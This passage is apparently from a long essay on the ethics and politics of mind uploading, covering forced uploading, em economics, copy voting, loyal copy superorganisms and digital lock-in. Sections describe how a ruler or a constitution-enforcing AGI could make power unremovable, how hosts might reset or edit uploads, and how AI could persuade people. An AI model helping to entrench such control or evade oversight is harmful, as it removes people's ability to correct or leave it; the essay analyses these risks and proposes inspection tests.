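Many philosophers reject the third premise. Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On such person-affecting views, creating a billion digital minds does not benefit them, because if they were never created, nobody would exist to miss out. Killing people to make room for digital minds would harm the people killed and benefit no one.

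This rules out replacement but not every kind of forced uploading. If people survive as their uploads and live for a thousand good years, the gains go to people who already exist, so a person-affecting view counts in favour of uploading them unless it also gives weight to their consent. This argument depends on whether the scanned person survives, which is one of the least certain points in the debate.

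Shulman and Bostrom think the strict version of the view has implausible results. Climate policy affects which children are born, which raises the non-identity problem again, so the view seems to imply that nobody has a reason to protect distant generations. The Arb Research critique replies that someone can deny that creating happy people is good in itself without accepting that an action is good only if it benefits a particular person. On asymmetric views, creating a happy life is neutral but creating a miserable one is bad, so there is a strong reason not to upload people into lives that might be terrible, and little or no reason to create more happy ones.

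### Rights and very large numbers

People who believe in rights reject the fourth premise. Shulman and Bostrom note that on many rights-based views, giving away your own possessions is generous but not required, and giving away someone else's is wrong. Forced uploading takes a person's body, and perhaps their life.

Few people think rights hold whatever the consequences, though. Most would accept breaking into a house to save a city. A defender of rights can allow exceptions to prevent disasters but not to create extra happiness, even 10²⁵ happy lives' worth. People in the city will die unless somebody breaks in, whereas nobody dies, suffers or loses anything if a possible digital mind never exists.

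Respecting everyone's rights would not fully protect humans if digital minds vastly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays every citizen, biological or digital, the same basic income. As digital minds multiplied, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. In its critique, Arb Research points out that welfare states already give disabled people extra support because they need more, and that few people call this unfair. Humans could claim a larger payment on the same grounds.

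### Can a concern for welfare side with humanity?

Caring more about the worst off does not easily avoid the conclusion. Suppose we replace one happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare, and repeat this until no humans are left. Each step raises both total and average welfare. Prioritarians give extra weight to the badly off, for instance by adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare. By that measure, a human with a welfare of 1 contributes 1 and the ten replacements contribute 10 each, so prioritarians must also count each step as an improvement.

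A view known as group prioritarianism applies the extra weight to groups instead of individuals. The more welfare a group already has in total, the less a further increase is worth. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and humans get a share $x$ of all resources, the value of the outcome is

$$\sqrt{1000 \times (1 - x)} + \sqrt{x}$$

This is greatest when humans get about 0.1 per cent. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, the best human share falls to 0.01 per cent. If the formula uses logarithms instead of square roots, each group should get half, however efficient the digital minds are. In every version, wiping out humanity makes things worse.

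The weak point is deciding what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it no longer protects humans. Uploads are especially hard to classify because they remember human lives and may think of themselves as human, in which case a world of uploads would still have humanity in it. The view also implies that a small benefit to a small elite could matter more than a large benefit to an enormous population of poor people. Still, it shows that someone who cares only about welfare can have a reason to keep humans around.

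### How sure would anyone have to be?

Someone unsure which moral theory is right might weight each theory by its probability. This causes trouble when the numbers are huge, because they can outweigh a theory's low probability. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which on the assumptions above is enough to run ten quadrillion digital minds. Even if total utilitarianism had only a 1 per cent chance of being true, converting the Earth would be worth 100 trillion lives on average, more than 10,000 for each person now alive.

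Under this method, the theory that implies the largest numbers determines the decision, however unlikely that theory is. This seems a better reason to reject the method than to upload people by force. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would devote all resources to super-beneficiaries, but they find it more plausible to set aside at least some for existing humans, even if that is probably not the best use of them.

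Doubts about consciousness also affect all digital minds at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that programs can be conscious, and that digital minds would then be 1,000 times as efficient as humans at producing wellbeing. Converting everyone would have 100 times the expected value of keeping everyone biological, but a 90 per cent chance of leaving a universe in which nobody feels anything. Keeping a biological population guards against that outcome. A utilitarian who cares only about expected value would still convert everyone, but anyone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst case has a strong reason not to.

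### Adding lives without taking any

The case for force also assumes that biological people stand in the way of creating more digital minds. Almost all the energy in the estimates above comes from sunlight that misses the Earth and from other stars. A total utilitarian could use all of that energy for digital minds and leave every biological person alone. As long as unused energy remained elsewhere, building more collectors would add digital lives without force.

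Once all the other energy was in use, the Earth's share would still be enough for ten quadrillion minds, so a strict total utilitarian would want to convert the Earth too. Someone who refuses has to care about something besides total welfare. The same dispute arises over whether an AI would give up a galaxy for humanity's sake.

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, this split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

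The Arb Research critique complains that they never explain the 90 per cent, and notes that Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that humans might find expensive new ways to live much better. But 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output would give each of today's eight billion people about 5 terawatts, roughly a quarter of the power the world now uses. It is hard to think of an ordinary human ambition that would need more.

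This compromise doesn't require uploading anyone by force, and volunteers could take their share with them into digital form. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making the arrangement last once digital minds vastly outnumber humans and think much faster. One option they suggest is creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They accept that building minds to want this may be objectionable, but point out that whoever designs a mind has to give it some preferences.

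## How would uploading change who holds power?

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave humans a small share of a world full of digital minds. Humans would keep that share only if nobody had both the power and the wish to take it.

Most people have some power because others need them. Employers need workers, politicians need votes, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Raising another worker, voter or soldier takes about twenty years, so nobody can quickly replace those who refuse. Copying uploads would let anyone with enough computers produce trained adults in minutes. A team of uploads running ten times faster than a brain could also do ten weeks of planning in the time its human opponents did one. Both advantages would go to whoever controls the computers, who may not be the uploads themselves.

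### Hanson's economy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what copying minds would do to an economy. He assumes that emulations, or "ems", arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human abilities, so employers still want human-like minds. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

A firm that wants more excellent lawyers today has to outbid other firms for them. In Hanson's model, it can copy an uploaded lawyer, or "em", instead. He told Gizmodo that an em's wage would fall to the cost of running its computer, its share of the cost of training, and whatever it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. Suppose the computer rents for $1 an hour and training one lawyer costs $100,000. If the firm makes 10,000 copies and each works 2,000 hours, training adds half a cent an hour, so each copy's wage is a little over $1 an hour.

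Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. He expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, who he thinks would be of the calibre of Olympic champions and heads of state. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asked why employers would not prefer humble workaholics who never complain.

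Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. If a free em works for $1.01 an hour on a computer that rents for $1, enslaving the em would save an owner only one cent an hour. But this protects people only after wages have fallen. The first firm to run a top engineer could still charge human prices for the work, so forcing someone to upload would be most profitable at the beginning.

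Biological humans could not live on an em's wage. In Hanson's model, they live on investments instead. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the value of what they own rises fast because the economy doubles every few weeks. People with no investments would need charity or a state willing to support them.

### Would the investments be safe?

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic. It argues that uploads this clever and fast would probably find a way to take humans' income, and that humans would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them.

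Hanson compares humans in the em economy to retirees, whom workers today rarely kill or rob. But retirees have votes and working children, and most workers expect to retire one day, whereas ems would not expect to become biological. Ems would still have a reason to respect property rights, since a court that let them seize human shares might later let other ems seize theirs. That reason would protect humans less against a law aimed only at biological owners, such as a special tax.

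The arrangement would also have to last a long time from the ems' point of view. Hanson guesses that the whole em era might last only a year or two, but his typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so ems would have one or two thousand subjective years to question why people who do no work should own so much.

### One voter, ten thousand copies

Lawmakers can repeal the laws that protect investments, so it matters who can vote. Imagine a town with 10,001 voters. One of them, Alice, copies herself 10,000 times the day before an election. If every mind has a vote, Alice and her copies now have 10,001 votes, and everybody else has 10,000.

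She could often win with far fewer. If the other voters split 5,100 to 4,900 against her candidate, 200 copies would be enough. At $1 an hour each, running them while the polls are open would cost less than a good poster campaign. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that the first emulations would cost about $40,000 an hour each, so buying elections this way would have to wait for cheaper computers.

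The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule | Result in Alice's town | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | Alice's group has 10,001 of 20,001 votes | Anyone who cannot afford copies, including most biological humans |
| One vote per original | Alice's group shares one vote, so each member has 1/10,001 | The copies, especially those that have become different people |
| A limit of one copy each, with full votes | Alice's group has two of 10,002 votes, if nobody else makes a copy | People who want more copies, and countries whose rivals have no limit |

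Dearnaley (2023), in *Uploading*, favours one vote per original. If a scan destroys the original, the upload inherits the vote, and any later copies have to share it, so nobody can gain votes by making copies before an election. Sharing a vote is fair enough on the first day, when the copies all agree, but much less so twenty years later, when they have different jobs, families and politics. The rule also gives no vote to a mind like Emma, who has no single original.

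Splitting one vote among a person and her copies would also create a new way to attack someone. A government that secretly ran 999 copies of a dissident could argue that she now had a thousandth of a vote. The law could count only the copies she had agreed to, but then the 999 secret copies would have no vote.

Limiting copying would avoid the choice between letting copies outvote the existing voters and denying copies the vote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would certainly restrict it. They might require parents to set aside enough money for the child's needs first, or issue a fixed number of permits. But copied files would be harder to find than these machines. Hanson thinks that controlling copying would take strong global coordination and surveillance, which are hard to maintain.

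He also thinks one vote per em would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by speed. An em running a thousand times faster than a human lives four thousand years between elections held four years apart, so it has much more at stake. But under this rule, a biological human would have a thousandth of that em's vote, and anyone who could afford faster hardware could buy more influence.

### Losing power to minds that share our values

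Humans might also give up power voluntarily, to minds that want the same things they do. A company might be able to design an AI that was content to be property, but a faithful upload would want what the original wanted, which usually includes wages, privacy and a say in the law. Many people would see denying uploads these things as slavery. A court might decide that existing laws already covered uploads before any parliament had debated it, and the rights they gained would be hard to withdraw.

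If uploads then became a majority, they could apply ordinary human ethics and still decide against having many biological humans. Governments spend generously on people who need expensive care, but only up to a point. If each member of a small group needed a trillion dollars to live decently, most governments would not pay, and some might quietly discourage the group from having children. Uploads could see biological humans the same way if the energy needed to support one human could support thousands of their own friends.

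The uploads would also have human reasons to be kind, since they would remember having bodies and some would have biological grandchildren. A tiny fraction of the Sun's output would make every living person rich, as discussed in the last section, so supporting humans would seem a burden only if the uploads were short of resources or wanted to use all of them. Well-meaning uploads could still displace humans, but this is not inevitable.

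One proposed safeguard would have humans govern the Earth and digital minds govern everywhere else. Each group could visit or trade with the other but could not vote in its jurisdiction. This might suit AIs that had never lived anywhere, but it would amount to deportation for someone uploaded by force, because the upload would strip her of her citizenship on Earth.

### Copies that act as one

The copies discussed so far are workers and voters, who can disagree with one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers groups of copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, which he calls superorganisms.

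Its leaders would start with one emulation and test its loyalty exhaustively, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software. They would save it in that state and run as many copies as they needed. Each copy would work for a short time, then agree to deletion before its values could drift, and a fresh copy from the same file would replace it.

A state could staff its whole army, police and civil service from a few such files, even with one officer for every resident. Rulers have usually had to worry that someone will refuse an order. If 10,000 soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about one in 22,000. If the soldiers are identical copies in identical situations, they all make the same choice, and the chance that nobody refuses is 99.9 per cent. The copies also share every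 weakness, so an enemy who can deceive one can deceive them all.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival by striking first but will lose 90 per cent of its own population when the rival strikes back. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism already deletes and replaces its members every day, so it would only be short of hardware for a while.

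The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Two distrustful countries could each send copies to a joint inspection team and restore every inspector to an earlier state after each visit. The inspectors could report a secret weapon but could not take other secrets home. Shulman thinks such methods could enforce a liberal constitution as well as a totalitarian one, and could make either very hard to remove.

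Hanson disagrees about how far this would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that teams share values much more than nations do, because it is hard to keep values aligned in a large group. Copies that adapt to different jobs become different people, and what they have learned can't easily be merged. Deleting them after each shift throws that learning away. Property rights and contracts already let people who want different things work together. He concludes that organisations of ems might be somewhat larger than today's, but would not span the world.

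This is a good argument about firms, which need to keep learning. It is weaker for soldiers and guards, because their employer may value obedience more than new ideas, and a coup might need their perfect loyalty for only a few days.

### Would it be safer to have emulation sooner?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. They think emulation would generally be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

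In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 histories in which fast enough computers, brain scanning and the necessary neuroscience arrived at different dates. He then estimated how many emulations a million dollars could run when the last of the three arrived. When computers came last, a million dollars could run one emulation at most, and often only a small fraction of one. Society would have plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals. When neuroscience came last, computers had sometimes been improving for decades, and a million dollars could run thousands or even billions of emulations. Sandberg's inputs were largely guesses, and he recommends treating the results with great caution.

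Eckersley and Sandberg also make a weaker claim, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer because the first emulations would then come from more people. If scanning came after that understanding, almost all emulations might be copied from a few brains.

They also think much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but expect it to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal. A thief who takes over a data centre could fill it with loyal copies and gain a workforce or an army overnight. They present all of these conclusions, and the advice that follows from them, as tentative.

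AI has since moved far ahead of emulation. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey thought that emulations, if they ever arrive, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The 2026 memo likewise predicts that even with AGI's help, the first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because neurons take months to grow in a dish and researchers would have to test the whole process on mice.

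If uploading began on today's computers, it would start gradually. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mostly because its synapses take up so much memory. All the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. But nobody has the neuroscience to run even one, and the stock of chips keeps growing, so the later breakthrough that worried Eckersley and Sandberg now looks more likely.

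Even so, their advice to hurry is now much less convincing. By the memo's calculation, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring emulation forward by about nine days. An early start was also supposed to slow the influx of cheap digital labour, but that labour will probably come from AI. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies reasoning much like Hanson's to AI, and gives a guess of a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years.

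Their point about security has held up better. Someone who steals 20,000 chips can run one emulation or, by the memo's estimate, at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model, so secure computers matter even if nobody is ever uploaded.

### Uploads as a route to safe AI

Some AI safety researchers hope to get the benefits of superintelligence by uploading people they trust. A 2025 proposal is based on the observation that a person and a faster copy of that person would want much the same things, which nobody can yet say of a person and an AI. Since nobody can scan a brain well enough to upload it, the proposal is to train a neural network to predict what one person will do, with the help of recordings from their brain. The trainers would supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to learn how the person thinks instead of reading off a decision already made. The result might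 be closer to a digital duplicate than an upload. It could then work on AI safety at high speed, ideally while governments paused more dangerous research.

Dearnaley had already objected to the general idea in 2023. Having human values does not make a person safe to trust with power over others, as Stalin's rule showed. Uploads would be no better aligned with one another than people are. If several could make themselves smarter, the one that improved fastest could dominate the rest, so most uploads would lose along with everyone else. Dearnaley thinks a society of uploads would need a trustworthy superintelligent AI to police it. If so, uploading does not avoid the problem of aligning AI, because researchers would have to solve that problem first.

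Supporters reply that many uploads could band together against a bad one, as people do now. That works for people partly because no criminal is vastly cleverer than the police. It might work for uploads if none could copy, speed up or improve itself much more than the others, but somebody would have to enforce those limits from the start.

According to the memo, uploads probably would not be useful enough to justify the risk. They could probably run no more than about five times faster than a brain, and an hour of thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the same person. A small error in the rules for how synapses change could leave an upload effectively drunk or insane. The memo describes a role for uploads mainly if the world halts AI development for long enough to build them. It puts the chance that they would help at all at 10 per cent and, if they would, the chance of such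 a halt at 10 per cent.

One of Dearnaley's commenters suggested making an upload safer by editing, monitoring and controlling it. The commenter called this "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake.

### Who would a race upload first?

A government that thought its rival was about to emulate someone might reason the same way. Shulman expects that if unrestricted emulation gave one country a large economic or military lead, others would drop their own rules to keep up. Consent rules would be among the first to slow a project down.

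*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first upload be an experienced AI researcher of suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder, who would understand the dangers and could develop safeguards. But a less scrupulous project could use the same criteria to choose its targets. Hanson also expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers, who have the most to lose.

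A project with many suitable candidates would not need force. If 500 people were qualified and each had a 1 per cent chance of freely agreeing, the chance of finding at least one volunteer would be over 99 per cent. If only five people had the necessary knowledge, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Officials could then pressure those five by telling them that the enemy was months away, that the evidence was secret and that millions would die if they refused. The candidates could not check any of this or ask an outsider for advice, so their signatures would be poor evidence of consent.

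For most work, AI would be cheaper and better than any of the five. That would change if governments agreed to halt AI development but left emulation alone. A country that wanted an advantage without breaking the agreement would then have to get it by emulating human minds. Experts would therefore be in the most danger during such a halt, which is also when uploads could do the most for safety.

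## Could a population be locked into digital form?

A country that pressured five experts into uploading would still have millions of biological citizens, who might one day replace the government and free the five. If the government had uploaded everyone, nobody would remain outside to do that. Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. For an uploaded population, it could take three forms:

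- **Lock-in of the medium:** people have no bodies to return to, or no habitable Earth to live on.
- **Lock-in of rule:** whoever controls the hardware controls everyone running on it, and nobody can remove them.
- **Lock-in of values:** someone has edited or persuaded people until none of them wants to leave.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in more broadly in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the philosopher William MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). They count a feature of society as locked in once a wide range of possible long-run outcomes has become much narrower. By this definition, a digital society could change governments many times and still be locked into digital form, provided that none of those governments was ever likely to bring back bodies.

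### No body to go back to

A destructive scan removes the body at once, but the other things biological people need would disappear more slowly. Farms and water systems would decay once nobody needed them. Whoever ran the computers might build power stations on the farmland or, in the extreme case, take the planet apart for material. Each step would make the next easier to justify, because fewer people could return to biological life anyway.

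Bringing back the human species might still be fairly easy. A human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the genomes of all eight billion people would take up about 1/300 of the storage needed for the raw images of a single brain. A system capable of uploading everyone could probably learn to grow children from those records and build them somewhere to live, though the children would be new people rather than the ones who were uploaded.

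To return an upload to a biological body, engineers would have to write its memories into a living brain, the reverse of scanning. A machine that set a million synapses a second would need between three and 32 years to set the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in one person's brain. The engineers would also need a blank brain. A body that grew up normally would already have a mind, and overwriting that mind would kill a person. A robot body would avoid both problems, and might satisfy an upload who mainly missed walking around outside.

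If people don't survive uploading, even a perfect return would not bring the originals back.

### A ruler nobody can remove

In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how a ruler might lock in power. In his scenario, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals their basic rights. The leader then reprograms the virtual world, or sends robots to alter the server, so that certain things, such as who is in charge, can never change. If the citizens are about to vote the leader out, the software blocks them or restores the world to an earlier state, such as before anyone suggested a vote. Only someone outside the virtual world could then change anything, and after a long period of space settlement, the server might be light years from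 anyone who cared.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists what has stopped rulers who wanted to keep their societies as they were. Rulers died, new generations held different views, governments could not watch everyone, and droughts and other natural events upset their plans. Digital rulers need not die, and a server with no room for more people might never have a new generation. Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weaker parts of his argument about this century's importance, and says he is far from confident in it.

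Such a ruler has more power when the population has no bodies. Chomanski suggests treating vulnerability as a matter of degree, so that someone is less vulnerable when they have more independent suppliers of what they need. An upload with twenty possible hosts is roughly as vulnerable as a tenant. If a single uploader destroyed everyone's bodies and owns the only data centres, the uploads have one possible host, and leaving it means ceasing to run.

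Even an immortal ruler might lose interest or make a mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a way for rulers to hand enforcement to an AGI instead. In Forethought's account, the procedure has four steps:

1. The rulers train an AGI that understands their constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. They give it power over the military and the police, including the power to stop anyone from building disloyal AIs.
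3. They store copies of it in several places, so that one accident cannot destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs doing the daily work learn and change, they reload the original to check that these AGIs still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means. The procedure could preserve everyone's right to leave just as well as it could preserve a tyranny.

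Storing a mind exactly doesn't guarantee that it will keep being applied in the same way. After ten thousand years, the reloaded original would know nothing about the society it was judging, so whoever briefed it would greatly influence its verdict. If it had misunderstood a clause at the start, the backups would preserve that misunderstanding too. Hanson adds, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, that firms, cities and nations can outlive any individual, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it keeps changing and breaking. Reloading the original is meant to correct such drift, but this assumes that someone can give an AGI a stable goal in the first place.

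### Ten copies

Suppose a regime keeps ten copies of its constitutional AGI. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, the losses are independent, and every January technicians replace the lost copies from a surviving one. The regime loses the AGI only if all ten copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

On average, that would take 10²⁰ years, or about seven billion times the age of the universe. The repairs matter as much as the number of copies. Without them, the last of the ten would fail after about 290 years on average.

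The result no longer holds if a single event, such as a war, a flaw in shared software or an order from the person in charge, can destroy every copy. If $c$ is the yearly chance of such an event, the yearly chance of losing everything is about $c + 10^{-20}$, which is effectively $c$ for any realistic value of $c$.

| Yearly chance of a shared disaster | Average time until total loss | Chance of lasting a million years |
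|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁰ years | Practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | A billion years | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | A million years | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | Practically zero |

An eleventh copy would not help in the last three cases.

Shared failures happen to ordinary data too. In 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost its private cloud, even though it kept duplicates in two regions to protect against such a loss. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google's operators had left one setting blank, which gave the fund's subscription a fixed term with automatic deletion at the end. This erased the duplicates in both regions. Backups with another company helped UniSuper recover.

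*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* recommends keeping copies on different hardware and software, in different places and under different administrators, and not depending on any single organisation. A dictator who gave copies to ten independent administrators would risk any of them refusing an order, selling a copy or quietly amending the constitution. If the dictator instead put one AGI in charge of all ten copies, a single fault in that AGI could ruin them all. Values that many separate organisations share may therefore be easier to preserve for a very long time than the rule of one person.

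A regime doesn't have to last a million years to matter, though. Even in the bottom row of the table, the average regime lasts 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history.

### When nobody wants to leave

A ruler who can edit minds could remove the wish for a body, but people could also lose that wish without a tyrant. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might be able to persuade humans easily, and that some changes of motive are hard to reverse because the person no longer wants to reverse them. This can happen to someone who didn't foresee the drawbacks of the change. MacAskill gives the example of a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to.

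Homesickness could disappear in this way even if every choice were voluntary. An upload who misses real food might pay for a small edit to stop missing it, and then see little point in funding research on new bodies. Friends who had already made the edit would recommend it, and employers might prefer workers who didn't miss having a garden.

The population's values can also change without any individual's values changing. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 residents are happy to stay for good, and the host lets only those ten and their copies be copied, so that their number doubles every year. After ten years there are 10,240 of them and still 990 residents who want to leave, so 91 per cent of the population is happy to stay.

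MacAskill expects that most future minds will be designed. He thinks the citizens of a dictatorship would then probably support it sincerely, and the dictator would not need to spy on them. He also worries that even without a dictator, parents who can choose their children's values may end moral progress without meaning to, if that progress depends partly on young people growing up with different views from their elders.

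The three forms of lock-in would strengthen one another. If people no longer wanted bodies, they would not object to the host building over the last habitable land, and the ruler would no longer have to block any votes. A modest biological population would weaken all three forms, because it would keep bodies and land in use, live outside the server, and raise children the host had not designed.

### From ten years to forever

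Rulers could also reach permanent lock-in without planning that far ahead. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the government can stay in power indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls from one term to the next. If the risk is 10 per cent in each of these lengthening terms, the government has about a one in three chance of completing ten of them, which would take a little over 10,000 years. It will eventually lose power. If the risk halves each term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, there is an 81 per cent chance that the government never loses power.

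People who fear disorder might welcome a government like that. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions remain as frequent as they have been, but in digital time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose a society of uploads runs a thousand times faster than a brain and has one upheaval per subjective century. Its biological neighbours would see one about every five weeks, or about 800 in an 80-year lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require ultra-stable peace and protection of people's property.

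They suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce permanent agreements, could help provide this. If two parties distrust each other, the less sophisticated one might design the bot and the more sophisticated one inspect it, which makes a hidden trick less likely. But this fails if the less sophisticated party can't build a capable enough bot. Uploads negotiating with a superintelligent host probably couldn't, and would then have to trust a bot the host had made.

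MacAskill expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, but it could hold even if lock-in isn't certain and no particular form of it is likely.

### What could break it?

Hanson thinks competition would defeat most attempts at lock-in. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to Karnofsky, he points out that uploads in a competitive economy would do nearly all the work, including building and cooling the computers they run on. A ruler who restored the population from an old backup would get workers trained for obsolete machines. Spies and censors are also expensive. Hanson doubts that reading the surface of people's thoughts would add much to hearing everything they say, because rebels can talk indirectly and enforcers can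 be lazy or corrupt.

A small slowdown matters a great deal when growth is fast. If a free society and a controlled one start with economies of the same size, and the free economy doubles every 30 days while the controlled one doubles every 33, the free economy will be twice as large as the controlled one after 330 days and eight times as large after 990.

Hanson does worry about a world government, which would have no competitors, and about places that take very few resources to defend. Karnofsky replied that remote space settlements might be such places, and that a ruler could reset people's minds while keeping the results of their research. Space settlement could also begin early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

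In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Karnofsky added that a society can lock in some things that have great moral importance but little effect on its ability to compete. A ban on returning to bodies is probably one of them. Bodies and land are expensive, so a host that refused to provide them might even grow faster than one that did. Competition could therefore make it easier to lock a population into digital form, while making it harder to lock in a ruler.

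Uploads could escape to a rival host only if the rival wanted them. Chomanski's hopes for competition depend on uploads being able to earn an income, but if AIs do most of the work, an upload may have nothing to offer a new host. A commenter on Hanson's post compared uploads to dairy cows in a world with a photocopier for cows, where even the most productive cow could not negotiate for anything.

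Rulers might also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could reflect and give up power, but a dictator need never hear an opposing view. He also thinks that people who seize global power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. Hanson's observation that people's values change over a lifetime is more hopeful, since an immortal ruler would have plenty of time to change. But the ruler's values could also get worse, and the residents would have no say either way.

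Outside shocks are the least dependable way out of a lock-in. Better forecasting and spare copies would protect a digital society from most natural disasters. New inventions could still disrupt it, though MacAskill expects them to become rarer as fewer remain to be made. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. That competition would keep a lock-in from lasting forever, but it would come too late for anyone uploaded this century who did not survive until then.

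### Would a permanent ban be a lock-in too?

Governments alarmed by these risks might permanently ban uploading for everyone. To keep the ban in force, they would have to monitor every suitable scanner and computer in the world and stop later generations from changing it. That would require much of the same surveillance and political control that a digital dictator would use.

MacAskill calls a similar problem the "lock-in paradox", because a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson quotes him on Overcoming Bias and replies that this solution could itself cause values to be locked in, since a central power strong enough to limit competition between values may also be strong enough to freeze them.

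A ban on uploading would also be irreversible for people who died while it was in force. About 60 million people die every year, and if uploading worked, some of them would want to try it despite the risk. But everyone else could upload later if a future government lifted the ban.

A ban that lapsed unless voters renewed it every ten years would lock people in much less. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the ban would last a century on average, and voters could end it sooner if scanning became safe. Such a ban fits Bostrom and Shulman's advice to avoid too many specific permanent choices early on, particularly any that might remove the will to reverse them.

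### Testing whether people can leave

To check a host's claim that its residents are free to go, outside inspectors would have to watch people leave. They should pick residents at random from a complete list that includes anyone the host has paused, since the host could otherwise pause everyone likely to ask to leave. If 300 of those picked want to leave and all 300 succeed, the inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that the host blocks fewer than one request in 100. If hardly anyone wants to leave, the inspectors will need to know what the residents wanted before the scan and what the host has edited since.

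Residents also need somewhere to go, and a promise to build bodies one day is not enough. Some volunteers should already have moved into biological or robotic bodies and lived in them for a year, or moved to a computer with a different owner. A second data centre belonging to the same host doesn't count, because one error by the host could delete the data in both, as happened with UniSuper's two cloud regions.

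If the host has to approve each departure, it can refuse the people with the most to complain about, or keep them waiting. A month's delay lasts 83 years for an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain. Inspectors should therefore check whether residents the host wants to keep can leave, and measure the wait in the resident's own time.

Finally, inspectors should check what people remember. A host could restore everyone to the day of their scan before releasing them, so that nobody outside heard what had happened on the server. An inspector could privately give each resident a random number some weeks before they left and ask for it afterwards. This would catch a simple reset, but not a host that could write the number into an older copy. Inspectors would also have to make sure the host had not kept a copy running. Otherwise, one Dana would go home while another, who also remembered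 asking to leave, was still on the server.

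## What protects people now, and what would protect uploads?

There are no upload hosts to inspect yet, but companies already make much cruder copies of people, called digital duplicates. These are AI models trained on a particular person's messages, voice or interviews to imitate that person, who is often dead. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes start-ups that use emails, photos and voice recordings to build simulations for families to talk to.

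### How much of a person does a duplicate copy?

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, and each person also filled in surveys. A language model then used this material to predict the person's answers to questions the researchers had held back, on subjects such as politics, religion and family.

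| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model that knows only age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
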